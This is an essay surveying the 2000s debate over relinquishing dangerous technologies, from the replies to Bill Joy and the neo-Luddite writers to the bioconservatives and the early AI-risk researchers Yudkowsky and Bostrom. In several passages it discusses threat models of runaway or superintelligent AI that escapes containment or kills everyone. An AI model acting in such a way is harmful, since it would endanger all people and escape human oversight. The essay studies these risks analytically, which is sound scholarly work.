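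Kurzweil rejected what he called broad relinquishment, which means abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology. He favoured fine-grained relinquishment, or giving up particular dangerous designs within a field. For example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that researchers refrain from building machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. A second safeguard was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A machine built this way has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so it can't keep multiplying in the wild.

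Kurzweil opposed broad relinquishment. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller parts, which many people are pursuing for many different purposes, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He thought a ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise.

A decent answer to Kurzweil's objection is that secret groups usually rely on discoveries, equipment and trained people from the open world. If the open laboratories stopped, underground work would continue, but probably more slowly. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge for this reason, before anyone had the discoveries to copy. Kurzweil's objection is stronger once a small team can do the work with published methods and ordinary equipment, and parts of genetics may have been close to that point already.

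Fine-grained relinquishment guards against accidents better than malice. A murderer with the right skills would ignore the Foresight Institute's guideline and build a machine that carried its own instructions. Kurzweil knew this and also wanted regulators, police surveillance and new defences. In his letter to Wired, he wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would give people more time to develop the defences. Bostrom proposed something similar two years later.

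Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. He estimated that the damage they did was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. Joy had already pointed out in his essay that a computer virus at worst disables machines or takes down a network. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. That is probably true, but programmers learned to fight computer viruses through thousands of attacks that rarely hurt anyone, and doctors might not get that much practice against an engineered plague.

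The transhumanist Max More opposed relinquishment more firmly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000) put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect, and that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with huge medical, commercial and military uses. If only the responsible countries stopped, they would disarm themselves. More therefore wanted open societies to develop these technologies faster, so that they would have the best defences when an attack or accident came from elsewhere.

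More also accused Joy of not doing his homework. Joy does seem not to have read the transhumanists' own writings, but More was careless too. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had prompted Joy's concerns, when it was between Kurzweil and Searle. He also wrote that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines, but Joy did, and doubted that people who downloaded themselves into robots would still be human.

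More's nuclear example is less one-sided than he made it. The weapons did spread, but most countries that could have built them chose not to. The argument about disarmament also depends on the technology. Having the best vaccines makes a country safer when somebody else releases a germ, but being first to build a machine it can't control does not. More agreed that "runaway" AI was a danger and that it had received less attention than nanotechnology, but he wanted people to look for ways to contain it while the research went on. That makes sense if they can find those ways in time. Joy thought they couldn't, though neither he nor More had much evidence.

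Other critics rejected relinquishment because they doubted that the feared machines would ever exist. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos wrote that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, let alone copy themselves. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that people should not relinquish the knowledge, but called Dertouzos's scepticism shortsighted.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, made the best version of the sceptical case in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that he thought nothing would slow technology down because he looked only at the technology. People had made the same mistake in the 1950s about nuclear power, which was supposed to put a small reactor in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried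 neighbours and treaties slowed its progress drastically. Genetically modified crops had recently run into similar trouble, after looking unstoppable a year earlier.

Brown and Duguid's longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), also challenged the argument about self-replication. They argued that nothing replicates independently of its environment. An invasive seaweed was spreading across the sea floor off France and California, but it needed a suitable habitat without predators. Artificial replicators were much more delicate, and according to Merkle they worked only in carefully controlled environments. People could therefore control a replicator by controlling its surroundings, as they had done with germs through sanitation and health codes.

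Brown and Duguid's argument partly supports Joy. If protesters and regulators can bring nuclear power almost to a halt, then technology isn't inevitable, and Kurzweil and More were too quick to call broad restriction hopeless. Brown and Duguid even thought that warnings like Joy's could help to prevent what they predicted. But the restraints they described work best on products that companies have to sell in public, such as tomatoes, because shoppers can't boycott an experiment they have never heard of. Joy could also fairly reply that people already provide a suitable environment for a germ.

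Brown and Duguid were least worried about intelligent machines, and that part of their argument has aged badly. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from giving a machine the language skills of a five-year-old. They cited a conference at MIT in 2000, where robotics experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. The Register speculated that somebody might one day prove that a machine can't be more intelligent than its inventor.

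These opinions are some of the best evidence from the time about why so few people wanted to restrict AI. Anyone who thought AI posed no danger had reason enough to leave the research alone without considering the Unabomber.

### Lost benefits

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling every bioengineered treatment because somebody might misuse the same methods. He also called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for any person, company or country in a competitive world. These are good objections to abandoning biotechnology, but Joy had not clearly proposed that. He accepted that genetic engineering might cure most diseases, and his main worry about it was a plague released deliberately or by accident. The economic objection is also weaker if all the competitors stop together, which is why verification matters so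 much.

Max More raised a more radical objection. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that was already killing everyone, one at a time, and thought Joy would prolong it to prevent a catastrophe that was only possible.

A rough calculation shows why this mattered so much to transhumanists. In 2000 there were about six billion people, and roughly 50 million died each year. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent. If a halt to research cut that risk by three percentage points, it would save 180 million lives on average, counting only people alive at the time. But if the technologies would otherwise have ended all death, delaying them by less than four years would lead to as many deaths as the halt prevented. Someone who expected only some better medicines would expect far fewer deaths from a delay.

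The sum changes if it includes future generations, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and a delay would not. Joy was thinking about the survival of the species, so this is probably the best reply on his behalf. His own reply was that near immortality was not the only possible utopia, that people's material needs had a limit, and that the Dalai Lama's ideas about compassion and responsibility for others might be a better guide. That is unlikely to persuade anyone dying of a disease that new technology could cure.

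More would have rejected some restrictions even if they worked. He wrote that if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it still might not be the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival inadequate and valued the unfettered search for knowledge. He acknowledged that his disagreement with Joy here was no longer about facts. People are entitled to take great risks with their own lives for knowledge, but the risks Joy described would fall on everybody, including people who would much rather just survive.

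### Coercion

Joy's critics also feared the police powers that a ban would need. More thought that adding enforcement to relinquishment would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia", although he left the full argument for another essay. Postrel made that argument at length in Reason. She argued that if anyone could build these technologies anywhere, inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and bathroom on Earth. She called Joy's proposals naive and totalitarian. In Wired, John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted that a worldwide police state would be no better at suppressing nanotechnology than the drug war had been at suppressing drugs.

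Joy admitted that verification would reduce people's privacy and freedom of action, and that many would resist it. The best defence of his position is that his critics had the same problem. If a single angry biologist could start a plague, governments would want to watch biologists whether or not they banned anything. Kurzweil himself proposed computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, and noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning phone calls for keywords. Joy at least hoped to stop the dangerous knowledge from spreading so far that everyone needed watching. If it had already spread, his plan would be as intrusive as Postrel feared.

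Vernor Vinge, a novelist who had written about superintelligence, said in his letter to *Wired* that a ban was probably a bad idea if the people enforcing it had to keep the banned technology for themselves. A police force with superintelligent machines would be very hard to vote out if nobody else had them. A ban on building such machines avoids this problem only if inspectors can enforce it without using the machines themselves.

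Brown and Duguid worried more about exaggeration. In the late eighteenth century Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outrun food, and his reasoning became an excuse for Britain's repressive Poor Laws. Similarly, people who thought humanity was about to die might treat civil liberties as a luxury. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a particular threat is exaggerated.

Two of Joy's correspondents, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the computer scientist Larry Smarr, suggested a gentler model. Both praised the biologists who had paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The biologists met at Asilomar in California, agreed on rules for containment and went back to work. Smarr thought the public trusted them more as a result. Joy's proposed oath for scientists is similar in spirit. But the biologists were a fairly small group who paused briefly, and their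 promise would not have stopped someone like Kaczynski.

### Kaczynski and the Luddites in the replies

Kurzweil was the only one of Joy's main critics who made much use of Kaczynski. He divided relinquishment into levels. The highest was Kaczynski's call to renounce all technology, and the next, which he called "slightly less sweeping", was giving up whole fields. This made Joy look like a milder Kaczynski, although Joy had praised the Industrial Revolution. Kurzweil also wrote that the senselessness of Kaczynski's tactics underscored the futility of his position, which doesn't follow.

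A little later in the same article, Kurzweil quoted "one observer" who thought that people can't get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski. He had used the same device in his book, and he again partly agreed with Kaczynski. He thought Kaczynski was right that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but disagreed with him about which were greater. Like Joy, Kurzweil drew on Kaczynski, but he did so to argue against restriction. That argument is hard to reconcile with his own proposal of fine-grained relinquishment, which works only if people can separate at least some of the bad parts from the good.

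More called Joy neither a Luddite nor a follower of the Unabomber, but placed him in a long line of theocrats and autocrats who attacked knowledge. He also compared relinquishment to the fantasies of "the most blinkered hippies of the '60s" and hoped that Joy would not become a Neville Chamberlain. Postrel mentioned in passing that Joy had "snagged" a scenario from the Unabomber's manifesto. Her subtitle called Joy's essay a "childish manifesto", which may have been an allusion to the Unabomber's.

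Brown and Duguid took care to defend Joy against the charge of being a Luddite. In 2000 they called him "no luddite" and an awe-inspiring technologist. In 2001 they objected that people usually call anyone who doubts a new technology a Luddite, even though the early doubters about nuclear weapons included Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work on the bomb. They added that real Luddites might have joined Joy's cause.

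They presumably denied the charge because they expected readers to think of it. But their defence relied on who Joy was. Kurzweil, too, thought the warnings had attracted attention because of Joy's credibility as a leading technologist, and compared him to the financier George Soros criticising capitalism. A graduate student who found some merit in the Unabomber's reasoning could not have expected the same treatment.

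## Neo-Luddite and bioconservative writers: Glendinning, Sale and McKibben

Joy and his defenders insisted that he was not a Luddite, but ten years earlier a few writers had begun deliberately adopting the name. In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian who became a leader of the neo-Luddites, wrote in *The Neo-Luddites* that Glendinning wanted to legitimize people who distrusted modern technology and prepare for a fuller statement of their goals.

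Glendinning's first principle was that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology". She thought technology was part of human creativity, but opposed the kinds that destroy lives and communities, and any that came from a worldview in which reason, possessions and technical progress are the keys to a good life. Her second principle, taken from Jerry Mander, was that all technologies are political. Mander, who had written a book calling for the elimination of television, argued that powerful interests shape technologies to serve themselves, so whether a tool is good or bad doesn't depend only on who uses it. Her third principle was that people judge technology too personally. Someone who says she couldn't live without her word processor, for example, is forgetting the workers harmed by toxic chemicals in electronics plants.

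She then listed six kinds of technology to dismantle: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. She included computers because she thought they caused disease and death, strengthened central political power and removed people from direct experience of life. She wanted to replace the six with solar, wind and water power, organic farming, and tools that their users would design and could understand.

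The list is hard to reconcile with the first principle. A country that dismantled its chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies would lose most of its industry and much of its medicine. Glendinning also thought that regulating or eliminating individual items such as pesticides was not enough, because society needed a new worldview. She was much closer than Joy to opposing technology wholesale, though she did want new technologies as well as fewer old ones. She wrote nothing about machines becoming intelligent or taking control, and her programme would have ended AI research only because it would have eliminated computers.

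### Sale and the Unabomber

Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) is a history of the original Luddites that draws lessons for the present. In an interview with *Wired* that year, recorded by Elon University, he described smashing a computer in front of 1,500 people at New York's Town Hall. He spoke for a minute and a half about how technology was destroying the biosphere, then broke the screen with one blow of a sledgehammer and the keyboard with another. "It felt wonderful," he said. He had only four minutes on stage and thought smashing the computer made a better statement than anything he could say.

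The FBI showed Kaczynski's typescript to several academics, including Sale, before the newspapers printed it. Sale's article about it in *The Nation* reached newsstands in September 1995, just as the manifesto appeared. According to Utne's *The Luddites are Back*, Sale called the text wooden, repetitive and badly argued, but wrote that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views". He considered its author rational and serious, and thought its central message was crucial.

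Sale was more guarded about what to do. In the extract that The Nation reprinted as *April 3, 1996* (2015), he agreed that reform isn't enough to change the direction of any important part of a society, and said he "might even agree" that revolution is necessary in certain circumstances. But he couldn't tell what kind of revolution Kaczynski meant. Kaczynski wrote that it need not involve violence and might consist of a gradual, painless change in attitudes, which Sale found a peculiar position for a man who had been killing people. Sale also noted that Kaczynski's actual advice was to promote instability and smash the remains of the system, and that Kaczynski's models were the French and Russian revolutions.

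Sale therefore shared much of Kaczynski's diagnosis and accepted, with some hedging, his argument against reform, but he did not defend the bombings. *Heed the Message, Not the Messenger* (1995), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece published that September, took a similar position. Its writer shared the fear that industrial society would bring economic collapse and environmental disaster, but thought very few people believed that killing could bring the system down.

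A writer for Utne remarked that Kaczynski could have lifted some of his points directly from the books of Sale, Mander or Glendinning. Fleming's archival work suggests the similarities come from shared reading instead, mainly of Jacques Ellul. In *interview with a luddite*, Glendinning (2012) jokingly called her circle "the Jacques Ellul bunch".

Glendinning's recollection is also the best account of how the bombings affected the neo-Luddites. Requests for interviews came "at a gallop" while the Unabomber was in the news, and every interviewer ended by asking whether she owned a computer. She was proud to say no until a friend gave her an old Dell in 2002. She thought Sale's book received more attention than it would have without Kaczynski. She and Sale also put on an unrehearsed play at a New York conference whose speakers included Bill McKibben. Sale, as a Luddite of 1811, attacked a psychiatrist's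 computer with a hammer. A few weeks later the *Village Voice* ran a cartoon mocking them, and *New York* magazine published a scornful article, "Die, Computer, Die".

The connection with Kaczynski brought these writers publicity and some ridicule. In Glendinning's account, written 17 years later, journalists laughed at people who challenged computers and lived in mud huts, but she doesn't mention anyone accusing her of sympathy with a murderer. People who smash computers on stage would probably attract cartoons even without the Kaczynski connection, and the name "Luddite" had sounded violent long before him. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* describes a later gathering called the Second Luddite Congress, where one man introduced himself as "one of the enemy" because he worked for an engineering firm. The other delegates took him for a fellow sceptic.

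### McKibben's threshold

Bill McKibben was more moderate than either of them and had more readers. He was an environmental journalist who had become known for *The End of Nature*, an early book on global warming. In *Enough* (2003) he argued that people should stop short of technologies that would change human nature. He wrote most about germline engineering, which means altering the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change.

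In *Enough*, McKibben presented germline engineering, robotics and nanotechnology as technologies that could each take people past "a point of no return". He didn't claim that earlier technology had been a mistake. *Design-A-Kid* (McKibben, 2003), an essay drawn from the same argument, said designer babies were new in the way nuclear weapons had been. A rifle was a deadlier bow and arrow, and people could think about it in some of the same ways, but he thought nuclear weapons raised entirely new questions, including the end of the world.

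A review reposted on the blog Afflictor quotes McKibben as saying that people now "just happen to be alive" when technological growth "spikes" and so starts to matter. Scientists had sequenced the human genome sooner than they expected, and he thought they might beat their own expectations again.

McKibben still accepted some uses of genetics, including gene therapy that treats a patient without changing her descendants, cancer treatments that use genetic knowledge, and screening that lets couples choose an embryo without cystic fibrosis. The Nation's reviewer, in *Germline Warfare*, thought he had convincingly answered the charge of being a Luddite, since he would neither withdraw antibiotics nor smash computers. This selective opposition sets him apart from Glendinning, who would have dismantled computers altogether.

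Eric Lander, who led the team that decoded the largest portion of the human genome, had already proposed a similar limit in 2000, when he called for an absolute ban on human germline engineering. He wanted anyone who wished to do it to have to persuade society to repeal the ban first, though he didn't necessarily think it should never be allowed. The recent calls to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it also put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

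McKibben opposed germline engineering even to prevent disease. He saw "no obvious line between repair and improvement", such as between preventing dwarfism and making a short child taller, and he doubted that anyone could enforce such a line in thousands of clinics. Salon's review *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003) replied that society can draw a line wherever it likes, as it does when it treats abortion at three months differently from abortion at eight months. This is a fair point about morality, but inspectors can check whether a clinic alters embryos far more easily than they can judge its reasons, so McKibben had a practical case for banning the technique rather than only some of its uses.

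### The argument from meaning and choice

McKibben's main objection was that germline engineering, even if it worked safely, would make people doubt whether their feelings and achievements were their own. He imagined a girl whose parents had bought her genes for a cheerful temperament. At 16 she feels unaccountably happy, and she can never find out whether she is falling in love or feeling the effect of a product that a company installed when she was a few cells old. The same doubt would spoil a runner's victories and a pianist's skill. The faith of a monk whose parents had chosen genes for piety would mean nothing, because he could not have questioned it.

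McKibben knew that parents already try to shape their children, but he argued that growing up largely consists of rebelling against an upbringing, and that nobody can rebel against a protein. Prozac, which he called a blessing for some people, also changes a person's mood, but a patient can stop taking it. In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, an exchange with the science writer Ronald Bailey, he quoted the biologist Leroy Hood's warning that engineers could not make all the complicated traits reversible. The parents would also be choosing for their grandchildren and everyone after them. McKibben therefore called these technologies the most "anti-choice" that anyone had thought of, and expected libertarians to agree with him eventually.

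Bailey, a libertarian, was not persuaded. He pointed out that nobody consents to the genes they are born with, so an engineered child would be no worse off than anyone else in that respect. He suggested that parents should be free to choose any gene that a reasonable person would accept, such as one that added 20 IQ points or protected against colon cancer. He also thought McKibben exaggerated what genes do, since a child with genes for perfect pitch could still ignore music. In *Enough Already*, his review of the book for Reason, Bailey noted that even identical twins differ a good deal in intelligence and personality. He added that if freedom depended on not knowing which genes had shaped you, cheap genetic tests would soon end it for everybody.

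Stephen Talbott, who edited a newsletter on technology and responsibility, made the most damaging version of this objection, although he shared McKibben's alarm and believed that the genetic engineers were promising disaster. In *Me and My Double Helixes*, Talbott (2003) called McKibben's reasoning self-defeating. If altered DNA turns a child into a robot, then people with unaltered DNA are robots too, whether their DNA came from chance or from a scientist. McKibben was telling people to use their freedom to refuse a technology, while arguing that proteins determine what people choose. Talbott also pointed out that parents change their children's bodies all the time. A child's diet can make the difference between a superb runner and an obese adult who never runs, and nobody concludes that the runner's victories are meaningless.

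McKibben could answer that the crucial difference is who did the programming. His own genes came from chance, but an engineered child would be carrying out somebody's plan. He came close to saying this in his reply to Bailey, when he wrote that the technology was really about power and that no individual had ever tried to exercise so much of it over another. That argument survives Talbott's objection because it doesn't require genes to determine everything. It also exposes a weakness in Bailey's test. Gregory Stock, one of McKibben's opponents, had written that devout parents might want a child who was more religious than they were. A reasonable person would probably accept protection from cancer, but it's much less clear that the child would agree to being made more religious.

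McKibben kept claiming that the child's life has lost its meaning, but an objection to parents' power does not prove this. The philosopher Sandel (2004), in *The Case against Perfection*, opposed genetic enhancement because the parents' desire for mastery troubled him. He did not rely on the child's freedom, since no child chooses her own genes. A reviewer for Leonardo Digital Reviews attacked the idea of a true, unchanging self, on which McKibben seemed to depend, and observed that Buddhist civilisations had flourished without this idea and suffered no epidemics of meaninglessness.

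### One refusal for three technologies

McKibben extended the argument from genes to machines, partly following Bill Joy, who recommended *Enough* as a "must-read" on technologies that threatened "even our species". Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves and kill enormous numbers of people. McKibben mentioned such dangers too, but he would have refused the technologies even if they did everything their supporters promised.

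In McKibben's best-case scenario, molecular machines would cure disease and repair ageing bodies, and robots would do the work, leaving people nothing to struggle against. The Nation's reviewer called this a "soft dehumanization". McKibben thought that people find meaning by meeting their limits, as a runner does in the 23rd mile of a marathon, and that death is the most important limit. If people could live for ever, he thought, every moment would be like every other and there would be no right time for anything. Because all three technologies would remove limits, he could reject them together without showing that each was dangerous in the same way.

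To show that people could refuse, McKibben compared them with the beavers behind his house. A beaver that hears water trickling through its dam has to come out and repair it. People build dams too, but they can also decide against them, and in 1999 the American government broke up a working hydroelectric dam in Maine so that fish could return to the river. McKibben thought this ability to hold back made people special, and that they would lose it if they gave in to germline engineering, because their descendants would want whatever their genes inclined them to want.

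McKibben's historical precedents were weaker. He admired Ming China for giving up its ocean-going fleet in the fifteenth century, Tokugawa Japan for outlawing guns, and the Amish for deciding together which machines to accept. Bailey replied that China's emperors and Japan's warrior class had made those decisions to protect their own power, without consulting the peasants. The Amish do choose for themselves, but anyone can leave them, and they let their neighbours drive cars. Even The Nation's sympathetic reviewer was uncomfortable with these examples. The reviewer also found elementary mistakes about genetics in McKibben's work, and regretted that McKibben named no company or institution that would have to change.

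McKibben answered Bailey's complaint about rulers by saying that voters should decide this time. Bailey rejected that too. He considered birth, disease and death personal matters, and wrote that "each one of us must be allowed to choose for himself". Salon's reviewer found McKibben most convincing on this subject, mainly because of the people he quoted. One was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who had said that democracy works for easy problems but not for issues too complicated for laymen.

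The reviews were mixed, and most critics argued with what McKibben had written. The novelist Margaret Atwood praised the book warmly in The New York Review of Books. Soft Machines' *Not Enough (Yet)* expressed surprise at how much it agreed with him about what it is to be human, but still supported continuing the science. Salon's reviewer thought McKibben came across as an "epic-scale fuddy-duddy", and Bailey called him a technophobe. Neither they nor The Nation's reviewer mentioned Kaczynski, although McKibben had shared a platform with Sale. By 2003, it seems, a respected writer could call for an end to research on intelligent robots and expect to be called old-fashioned rather than compared to a murderer.

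McKibben returned to AI in *Falter* (2019), discussing it and gene editing alongside climate change. He still feared for human meaning as well as people's physical safety.

### Dignity and the transhumanist replies

Reviewers tended to group McKibben with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* also included Joy in this group, although Joy, unlike Fukuyama, mainly feared mass death.

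In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, a combination of reason, emotion and moral choice that he called "Factor X". He warned that biotechnology could alter that nature and remove the basis for treating one another as equals, and he wanted governments to regulate the technology. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, argued that the disgust many people feel at human cloning can express wisdom they cannot put into words. He also thought that a life without ageing or death would lack seriousness. Both men were defending human dignity, and their arguments would apply even if the new technologies never killed anyone.

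Transhumanists called such people "bioconservatives", and James Hughes preferred "bioLuddites". In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes described an alliance between religious conservatives and left-wing critics of biotechnology. The alliance existed, and McKibben himself welcomed the environmentalists and feminists who had begun to work with conservatives against designer babies. Hughes argued that rights belong to persons, meaning self-aware beings with wishes and plans, whether or not they are human. He wanted governments to make safe enhancements available to everyone, to address the fear that rich parents would buy their children a permanent advantage.

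Nick Bostrom's reply, "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), distinguished dignity as the basic moral status that entitles someone to respect from dignity as a quality of excellence or nobility that people have in different degrees. He saw no reason why enhanced people should lack either. Societies that once denied full moral status to women and to people of other races had later extended it to them, and he thought they could do the same for posthumans. When Kass asked people to appreciate human nature as a gift, Bostrom answered that nature's gifts also include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that people are entitled to decline them.

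Bostrom also considered the fear that posthumans would enslave or kill ordinary people. He replied that people in modern societies already differ greatly in ability, and that laws and institutions generally stop the strong from slaughtering the weak. His reply is reassuring if people become healthier and cleverer over several generations, but much less so if a machine outclasses everyone at once, which he had already listed among the ways humanity might end.

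A bioconservative can still object that Bostrom and Hughes make equality fragile. If people have rights because of what their minds can do, then beings with far better minds may claim more rights, and people with severe mental disabilities may have fewer. Fukuyama raised the first worry in 2004, when he named transhumanism as one of the world's most dangerous ideas. He added that human virtues and faults are closely connected, so removing jealousy might also remove love. Bostrom and Hughes could reply that everyone above a certain minimum has the same rights, as most people today believe about adults of different intelligence. But a law to that effect would need the support of the enhanced, and Fukuyama doubted they would give it.

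### What someone who feared only extinction would need

Someone can argue for halting AGI research using very few of these writers' premises. A woman who likes computers and hopes that medicine will let her live to 200 could want a halt solely because AGI might kill everyone. Her argument requires her to believe that researchers could build AGI, that it would carry a serious risk of killing everyone, and that a halt would lower the risk enough to justify what people would lose.

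She doesn't need Glendinning's view that technologies serve the interests of the people who design them, or her call for a new worldview. Glendinning's claim that it isn't enough to eliminate individual technologies would count against her, because she proposes eliminating only one. She also doesn't need Sale's doubts about reform, since she is asking for a law or a treaty. And if Sale was right that industrial society was heading for collapse, she could worry less about AGI, because nobody would have the factories to build it.

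McKibben offers her more. She needs something like his claim that a new technology can differ so much from earlier ones that it needs its own rule, and she needs people to be capable of refusing something they could do. But her threshold is the point at which a mistake could kill everybody, which has nothing to do with parents designing their children. She can reject his views on running, death and the true self. She could even favour germline engineering while opposing AGI, so his refusal of all three technologies together would be unhelpful to her.

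She does not need Factor X either. She might want the bioconservatives' help only in arguing with someone who thinks intelligent machines would be worthy successors to humanity. McKibben could tell that person, as he told The Nation's reviewer, that people "remain a sweet, interesting, intriguing species". But she can also give a plainer answer, that it is wrong to kill eight billion people who want to go on living, whatever comes after them.

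The woman in the example resembles the transhumanists who feared AI. They had good reasons, unrelated to reputation, to keep away from McKibben and Kass. McKibben and Kass wanted to preserve ageing and death, which the transhumanists hoped to abolish, and the two sides were fighting over legislation. A transhumanist who declined to join the bioconservatives in 2003 may have disliked associating with them, but he also disagreed with them about nearly everything except the possible need to stop some research.

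Bailey's main reply to McKibben is also weaker against her argument. Bailey could tell McKibben to leave his own children's genes alone and let other parents decide about theirs, as the Amish do with cars. But nobody can opt out of extinction, so even a libertarian has some reason to let governments act. Her argument depends far more on the facts than McKibben's, however. If researchers proved that they could build AGI safely, she would have no objection left, while McKibben would still want them to stop.

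## What early AI risk researchers wrote about halting research, 2000–2014

The best known of the transhumanists who feared AI in the 2000s argued against halting research, though they could have called for a halt on grounds of extinction alone, without borrowing anything from McKibben. They mostly explained, with some relish, why a halt would fail. If they had privately wanted one and kept quiet for fear of sounding like Kaczynski, their writing ought to show more strain, such as disclaimers like Joy's or reasons too weak to have convinced the person giving them.

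### Yudkowsky on relinquishment

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "Singularity" is the point at which machines more intelligent than people start to change the world in ways that people can't predict. The institute intended to build such a machine itself and make it "Friendly", so that it would want to help people and wouldn't need restraining. Yudkowsky (2001) explained how to do this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Near the end he considered whether society should give up AI research, and marked the heading with a minus sign to show that he opposed the idea.

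He began by distinguishing AI from technologies like cloning and genetically modified food, which change society only if many people use them. Campaigners against those technologies can succeed by keeping them rare, which he thought was at least vaguely plausible. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" because a single success could transform everything. A ban on either would therefore have to stop anyone from ever succeeding.

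Joy had written that "we" should relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Chips would keep getting faster, continuing the decades-long trend known as Moore's law. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of a lone hacker in a basement, and finally somebody might create it by accident. He suggested that anyone who also wanted to stop chips from improving should first test the idea by trying to get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

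Governments have reached narrow agreements without first solving larger problems. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while hunger and dictatorship continued, so world hunger is a poor comparison for a ban on AI. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that such a ban would fail if it were breached even once.

The difficulty of preventing a breach depends on how much computing power AGI needs, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew. If a basement computer is enough, his argument is nearly unanswerable. If AGI needs a building full of specialised chips, inspectors have something to look for, and the treaty his own institute published in 2025 relies on this. But better algorithms would gradually make AGI possible on smaller computers, so the treaty's weak point is still the problem Yudkowsky raised years earlier.

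He also thought that delay could make the outcome worse. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, but not to build a Friendly one, which depends on understanding. While computers were slow, only exceptionally able researchers could succeed, and he hoped such people would also see the need for safety. Given vast computing power, "any good hacker" might manage it, so a law that held back researchers while chips improved would pass the job to less capable people. If society outlawed AI research or treated all of it as irresponsible, the leading project would more likely belong to a fringe group or a rogue state.

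Yudkowsky's argument depends on brilliant people also being careful, but he offered little evidence that they are. He also didn't account for the value of the extra years a pause would provide. He wrote that inventing a theory of Friendliness takes the same intelligence however fast computers are, but a hard problem can still take a long time to solve, and people who favour a pause want that time.

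Yudkowsky rejected ordinary regulation as well. He expected lawmakers to demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, unbreakable rules for restraining a machine, and he thought this misunderstood how an AI would think. He also doubted that a court could check compliance. An inspector can tell whether a nanotechnologist has encrypted a device's blueprint, but programmers who didn't understand Friendliness could write software that only looked right.

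Yudkowsky opposed regulation and wanted neither a ban on AI research nor a review board. This suggests that his reason for not calling for a ban wasn't fear of being compared to Kaczynski. Someone who wanted to slow AI but feared that comparison could safely have asked for a review board, since nobody associated review boards with his bombings.

He did worry that opponents of technology would lump him in with other AI developers. If a "technophobic panic" turned the public against AI, he expected people to tar Friendly AI "with the same brush". The idea that stigma kept researchers from backing a halt requires roughly the opposite fear, that other technologists would lump them in with opponents of technology.

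He had little respect for those opponents. He attributed the appeal of relinquishment to an urge to do something, anything, about a threat and a tendency to flinch from unpleasant possibilities. He called some of their tactics unethical and destructive, without saying which opponents used them. Elsewhere in the paper he used the word "Luddites" for people who see value in pain and death, though he acknowledged they might be right. His pages on relinquishment don't mention Kaczynski.

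Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. A critic could also explain Yudkowsky's own view in a similar way, since people who long for a technology may be reluctant to consider doing without it. Yudkowsky longed for a Friendly AI, which he hoped would bring everyone "life without bound, without end".

He recommended "selective support" instead of bans and regulation. This means choosing a technology one favors and trying to speed it up. Each new supporter helps a little, without anyone having to win a vote first. Bostrom's differential technological development also includes slowing down dangerous technologies, which selective support does not.

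By 2008 Yudkowsky had softened slightly. In a book chapter on AI and global risk, he sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. Halting a technology usually requires everyone, which he thought impossible. Slowing one requires a majority, which is possible but takes years of work, some luck, and people willing to devote their whole lives to it. Speeding one up requires only a small group with money. He thought $100 million would be hard to raise, but much easier to get than global political change. This was a sensible way for a small institute to choose its own work, but a weaker reason for thinking that nobody should start a movement for such change.

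### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

Bostrom objected to bans in 2002 because he thought it would be exceedingly difficult to make one watertight in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least for technologies that don't rely on rare materials or large factories. He added that a leaky ban is sometimes good enough, as with the chemicals that destroy ozone. His objection is therefore weaker for AI if it needs scarce chips from a few enormous plants. But Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner at the time, so he had no reason to look for such exceptions.

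Bostrom (2009) later made a more general claim, which he called the "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity* and repeated it in *Superintelligence*. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them.

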